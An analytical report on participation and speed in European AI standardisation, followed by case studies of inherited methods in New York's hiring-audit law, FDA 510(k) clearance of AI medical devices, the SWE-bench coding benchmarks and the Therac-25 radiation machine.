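EU funding has visibly affected how JTC 21 works. In January 2023, SBS and ETUC started a group on inclusiveness, which publishes a newsletter explaining the committee's work to about 500 subscribers. ANEC has experts in every working group. But grants that pay for attendance can't provide a vote, and they do little about the national committees where companies have majorities. The Commission's evaluation found that the four bodies think uneven national participation harms their influence in Europe. Paying a consumer expert to sit on the French or German committee might therefore achieve more than sending another one to Brussels.

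National hubs try to help at that level. Britain's AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute launched in 2022 with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, offers training, events and a free database of AI standards. This helps people who don't know which standards exist or how to comment on them, but the hub doesn't pay for the months of meetings that follow. More than two years after its launch, civil society still had only those two people on BSI's committee, although there may have been fewer before.

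NIST's zero drafts give most outsiders their easiest chance to influence the text of a standard. NIST gathers ideas, publishes an early draft for comment, and later submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. A university or small company can therefore suggest wording before a committee has settled the outline, without joining a national body or travelling.

However, NIST chooses which comments to accept, and a large company can write more of them. The national members can still rewrite or reject the draft, so they might remove a suggestion that NIST accepted, at a meeting the person who made it can't attend. Other countries may also see a zero draft as an American proposal, especially now that NIST's AI centre is meant to ensure American dominance in international standards. NIST could reduce both problems by publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main comments and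 by inviting foreign experts to help with the draft.

### Participation against speed

Each additional participant can add comments that a committee has to deal with. If a draft receives 600 comments and a working group can settle 40 per meeting, it needs 15 meetings. If the timetable allows only ten, the group has to leave 200 comments unresolved or rush through all 600.

JTC 21 now has a timetable of this kind, with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Anyone in a member country can comment during the public enquiry, even without joining the national standards body, so the right to take part is unusually broad when time is shortest. The decision to let some drafts skip the final vote adds to the pressure. A company with four experts can send one to each meeting to defend its comments, while a single union representative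 who follows several standards has to choose which meetings to attend.

But excluding people doesn't guarantee speed. The dispute over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality-management work by more than a year, and unions and consumer groups don't seem to have caused that delay. The companies pushing for adoption were among the best-represented participants. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and disagreement over a difficult text would explain the delay just as well.

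When people take part matters more than how many do. A committee can settle an objection to its definition of risk in an afternoon if someone raises it before drafting begins, but might need a year if 30 pages already depend on that definition. Inviting the affected groups to the first meetings, and paying them to attend, could therefore save time overall. It won't help where people simply disagree, such as over how much unfairness in lending is acceptable. Quick consensus on such a subject may only mean that the people who would have objected were absent.

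On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that it would cut the average time for developing a European standard from about six years to four, help small firms take part and make the process more transparent. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider it. Shorter deadlines would help large companies most unless the other groups also get more money, because a group with one expert can't review a long draft in a week the way a company with a standards department can.

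## When does following existing practice lead to a poor choice?

Committees that are short of time often have good reason to reuse an existing method, but the old method sometimes doesn't suit the new job. Whether keeping it was a correctable mistake depends on whether a better option was practical and whether the inherited part caused the problem. The answers differ for a law on hiring software, a process for clearing medical devices and a test of coding ability.

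### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an impact ratio as one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The notice describes this as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is:

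0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Under the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no threshold, so a tool with a ratio of 0.75 can stay in use unless it breaks another law.

The ratio also leaves out a lot, as these invented results show:

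| What the tool does | Impact ratio | What the ratio doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women | 0.75 | The 10-point gap could be chance, because the margin of error is 13 points |
| Selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women | 0.75 | Chance is very unlikely, because the margin is 4 points |
| Selects 98% of men and 90% of women | 0.92 | It rejects women five times as often |
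| Selects 40% of each group at random | 1.00 | It is useless for finding good staff |
| Scores half of each group above the median, but puts 8% of men and 2% of women in the top 5% | 1.00 | If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio is 0.25 |

The last result is possible because the city's rule for tools that score applicants compares the share of each group scoring above the median, while employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be much higher.

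Missing data can distort the ratio even more. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants who said they were women, so the ratio is 1.00. Another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the true ratio is 0.67.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) did a similar calculation for real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is extreme because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. But when the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was still 28%.

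Their study covered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants. A little over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. A similar share contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, so auditors evidently disagreed about even this simple formula. Some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

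For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the employers that published nothing broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two companies could use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Employers also have a financial reason to decide they are exempt. The paper puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.75 could support a much more expensive discrimination claim.

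The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that most of the test complaints the Comptroller's staff phoned in never reached DCWP, and that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer instead. Timko and Schmidt's firm carries out bias audits and could benefit from stricter enforcement. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found little wrong, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without them.

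The city had good reasons to use the federal ratio. Employers and auditors already knew it, and large employers already reported on their staff using the same categories. A new measure would have started another argument in a rule-making process that had already needed two drafts.

But the city copied only part of the federal method. The section of the guidelines cited in its rule also warns that a large difference may mean little when the numbers are small, and that a smaller one can matter if it is statistically significant. The guidelines also require an employer whose procedure produces a low ratio to justify that procedure as relevant to the job. City auditors already have the numbers they need to calculate a margin of error, so requiring one would have added almost no work. Omitting that requirement was a remediable error, or third-degree path dependence.

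The law's poor results came mainly from the city's own narrow definition of a covered tool and its weak enforcement, not from this error. There were only 18 reports from 391 employers, which would have been disappointing even with a perfect formula.

The borrowed categories may soon refer to an abolished form. DCWP's rule takes them from the EEO-1, a workforce report that large employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing this report. On 16 October, the EEOC also sent a final rule to the White House for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, with January 2027 as the expected effective date, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The impact ratio would still apply because the city wrote the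 formula into its own rule. But if employers stopped asking applicants for their race and sex, auditors would have even more missing data.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a 1976 procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ if the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions about safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers can often show equivalence with laboratory tests or stored scans, without a trial on patients.

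Comparing a new device with its predicate, the earlier device it is judged against, does not test whether patients do better with the device than without it. It could also let small losses accumulate. Suppose one scan reader finds 90% of tumours, and the FDA accepts a second that finds 88% because the gap is small enough to count as equivalent. If four more devices are each compared with the one before and each loses another 2 percentage points, the newest could find only 80%.

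Equivalence is hardest to defend when the predicate worked differently. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices they traced came directly from a predicate without AI. For example, an older program might measure a shape that a doctor has outlined, while its AI successor finds the shape itself. The successor can fail in a new way, by missing the shape.

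*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Some manufacturers may have done studies without publishing them, but a hospital can't use those unpublished results to choose a device.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been involved in a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation had more recalls, but this doesn't prove that validation would have prevented them. Listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls, and their products may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

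The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing 510(k) in 2011, long before most of these devices existed. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, which the FDA had commissioned, concluded that the procedure generally didn't assess safety and effectiveness. The FDA has another route, De Novo, for lower-risk devices without a suitable predicate. In 2018 it used De Novo to authorize IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, after a study of 900 patients in primary care clinics.

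Whether a maker can afford such a study depends on how many people will use the device. If the study cost $2 million, the maker of a device that reads a million scans would need to recover $2 per scan. The maker of a device for a rare disease that reads 2,000 scans would need to recover $1,000 per scan, and might give up.

Comparison is also a sensible way to clear a slightly improved version of a proven device. If every software correction needed a trial, hospitals would use faulty versions for longer. Since Congress could not have anticipated today's AI in 1976, the original choice was at most second-degree path dependence. But continuing to rely on equivalence was probably a remediable error for widely used diagnostic tools whose predicates contained no AI. The warning was public, another route existed, and the cost per patient would have been small. A firmer verdict would require knowing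 how much harm the missing trials would have prevented.

### A coding benchmark and its successor

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source projects. The model reads a bug report and changes the code. It succeeds if the new code passes the tests the project's programmers wrote for the original fix. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems selected from 1,699 after three engineers had independently reviewed each one. AI companies soon began reporting scores on it whenever they released a model, although no standards committee had adopted it.

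The weakness was in the inherited tests. Programmers write such tests to check one particular fix, but another fix may be just as good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. A model that fixes the bug without creating a function of that name fails the test.

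OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the problems, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description hadn't asked for. These percentages don't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, because OpenAI had picked ones that o3 found hard. Still, the flawed problems found in the audit, about 82, make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

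Some models could pass flawed tests because they had seen the answers during training. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

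In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which had harder tasks but, like Verified, took its tests from the history of software projects. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its automated review, with a final human check, had found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers had found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

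By then, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the top model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 10% of the benchmark. It could pass them because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The errors could therefore make a model look better or worse than it was, so adding a fixed number of points to every score would not correct them.

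SWE-bench Verified was a reasonable choice in 2024. It used real bugs, a computer could score it, and OpenAI had checked it more carefully than the original SWE-bench. OpenAI notes that flaws are easier to find now because newer models can help look for them. The problems that emerged later are best described as second-degree path dependence, in which a choice that was reasonable given what was known at the time later proves inferior.

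OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro is harder to defend. OpenAI had just documented how tests taken from software projects can be faulty, yet it checked the new benchmark only for memorised answers and didn't audit the tests until after recommending it. If five engineers had each spent an hour on every task in a random sample of 100, they would have found about 30 broken tasks in 500 hours of work. That is a modest amount of work for results that OpenAI uses in safety decisions, so this was third-degree path dependence. The poor choice lasted only about five months, because a company can stop reporting a benchmark without rewriting a law or retraining its customers.

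| Inherited choice | Was a better option available? | Was switching affordable? | Did the choice cause the loss? | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio without a margin of error | Yes, in the guidelines themselves | Yes | Only a small part of it | Third |
| AI diagnostic tool cleared against a device without AI | Yes, a patient study | Probably, for widely used tools | Partly, but nobody knows how much | Probably third |
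| SWE-bench Verified in 2024 | None that was clearly better | Unclear | Yes, as its flaws began to matter | Second |
| SWE-bench Pro in 2026 | Yes, an audit before recommending it | Yes | Yes | Third |

### Throwing away something that works

Replacing an established practice can be even worse than keeping it. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, independent safety devices that stopped the beam if the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died.

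The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had reused some software from the older Therac-20. One fault appeared when an operator edited the treatment settings quickly. Investigators later found the same fault in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses because the hardware prevented an overdose. The Therac-20's good safety record therefore made the software look more reliable than it was.

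This error was also remediable, because the older machine already had the better option and keeping it would have cost little compared with the harm. Engineers who want to remove an old safeguard should first find out what it has been catching. A city that wanted to replace the impact ratio could likewise require both measures for a year, then check which biased tools each one missed.

### When inheritance tends to fail

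A few cases can't establish a general rule, but one feature these failures share is that the thing being measured had changed. The 1978 guidelines work best for something like a written test with a single pass mark, but a vendor's scoring tool may serve many employers with different cut-offs. An audit that pools their data can hide what happens at each employer. The cybersecurity definition of an incident is similarly a poor fit for chatbots that harm their users without any attacker.

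This could also happen with Europe's cybersecurity standard for AI. Nannini and colleagues point out that important research on attacks against AI agents appeared after the drafting cycle, and the working drafts of early 2026 did not yet reflect it. Before reusing an older method, a committee could list the method's assumptions about the system, such as that it has a fixed set of functions or that a person approves each action, and check whether they hold for an agent.

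Following existing practice also tends to fail when people can improve a proxy without improving what it is meant to measure. In the first hiring example, the employer could raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.81 (30% divided by 37%) by rejecting three more men, without interviewing any more women. As *Null Compliance* notes, employers and software developers have strong incentives to aim for 0.80, although it is only a rule of thumb. ISO's definition of risk can cause a similar problem if a company treats its own objectives as a proxy for other people's safety.

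A poor method can still be fixed if evidence of its failures reaches someone who can change it. OpenAI ran the coding tests, found the faults and could stop using the benchmark without anyone else's approval. A rejected applicant in New York usually can't tell whether the law covered the tool, and may not reach the right department with a complaint. Gerchick and colleagues also found that some employers and auditors post each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which hides the older results. The FDA receives reports of recalls, but a device can generally still serve as a predicate after its manufacturer voluntarily recalls it.

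Feedback may explain why some of these errors lasted longer than others. The tests in SWE-bench Pro measured programming skill poorly, but OpenAI withdrew its recommendation within months. DCWP has had evidence of problems with its audits since at least 2024 and still plans to rely mainly on complaints.

### Which remedies would have helped?

A review date makes a committee reconsider its choice, but the interval has to match how quickly the method becomes outdated. On ISO's usual three-year schedule for Technical Specifications, SWE-bench Verified would have come up for review in August 2027, 18 months after OpenAI abandoned it. For benchmarks, it would be better to require an audit after a specified event, such as the first score above 50%. A fixed date suits a law better, but only if somebody collects evidence before then. Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, but repeating the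 same calculation doesn't show whether it is the right one to use.

Pilots are good at finding common problems cheaply. In the New York study, 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1. If five independent auditors had tried the formula first and each had the same 54% chance of producing such a ratio, the chance that none would do so is:

0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02, or 2%

DCWP would almost certainly have learned from a voluntary pilot that its definition was unclear. It would have been much less likely to learn how many employers would treat themselves as exempt, because the volunteers would already have agreed to an audit.

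Dividing a standard into modules lets a committee replace one part without reopening the rest. New York could keep its table of applicants and selections, which almost any measure of bias would need, and put the formula and the categories in separate schedules. If the federal form disappeared, DCWP would have to revise only the schedule of categories. ETSI's plan to put the security fields for AI incidents in a separate part has the same advantage. But modules can depend on each other in ways that nobody has written down, as the Therac software depended on the hardware around it.

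Translating records between formats helps people compare old and new ones, but it can't recover information the old records left out. Gerchick and colleagues converted 44 audit reports from PDFs and web pages into a single dataset. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and extracting the data, yet 86% of the audits gave no date for the tool's first use, and 62% did not identify the job. The researchers recommend a standard machine-readable format and a central public collection, which would have made most of this work unnecessary.

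If two formats record the same facts, automatic translation can also make it cheaper to leave the old one. In the earlier example of a hundred organisations using an outdated standard, translation might cut the switching cost from 5 to 3. A joint move would then be worthwhile, but someone would still have to organise it.
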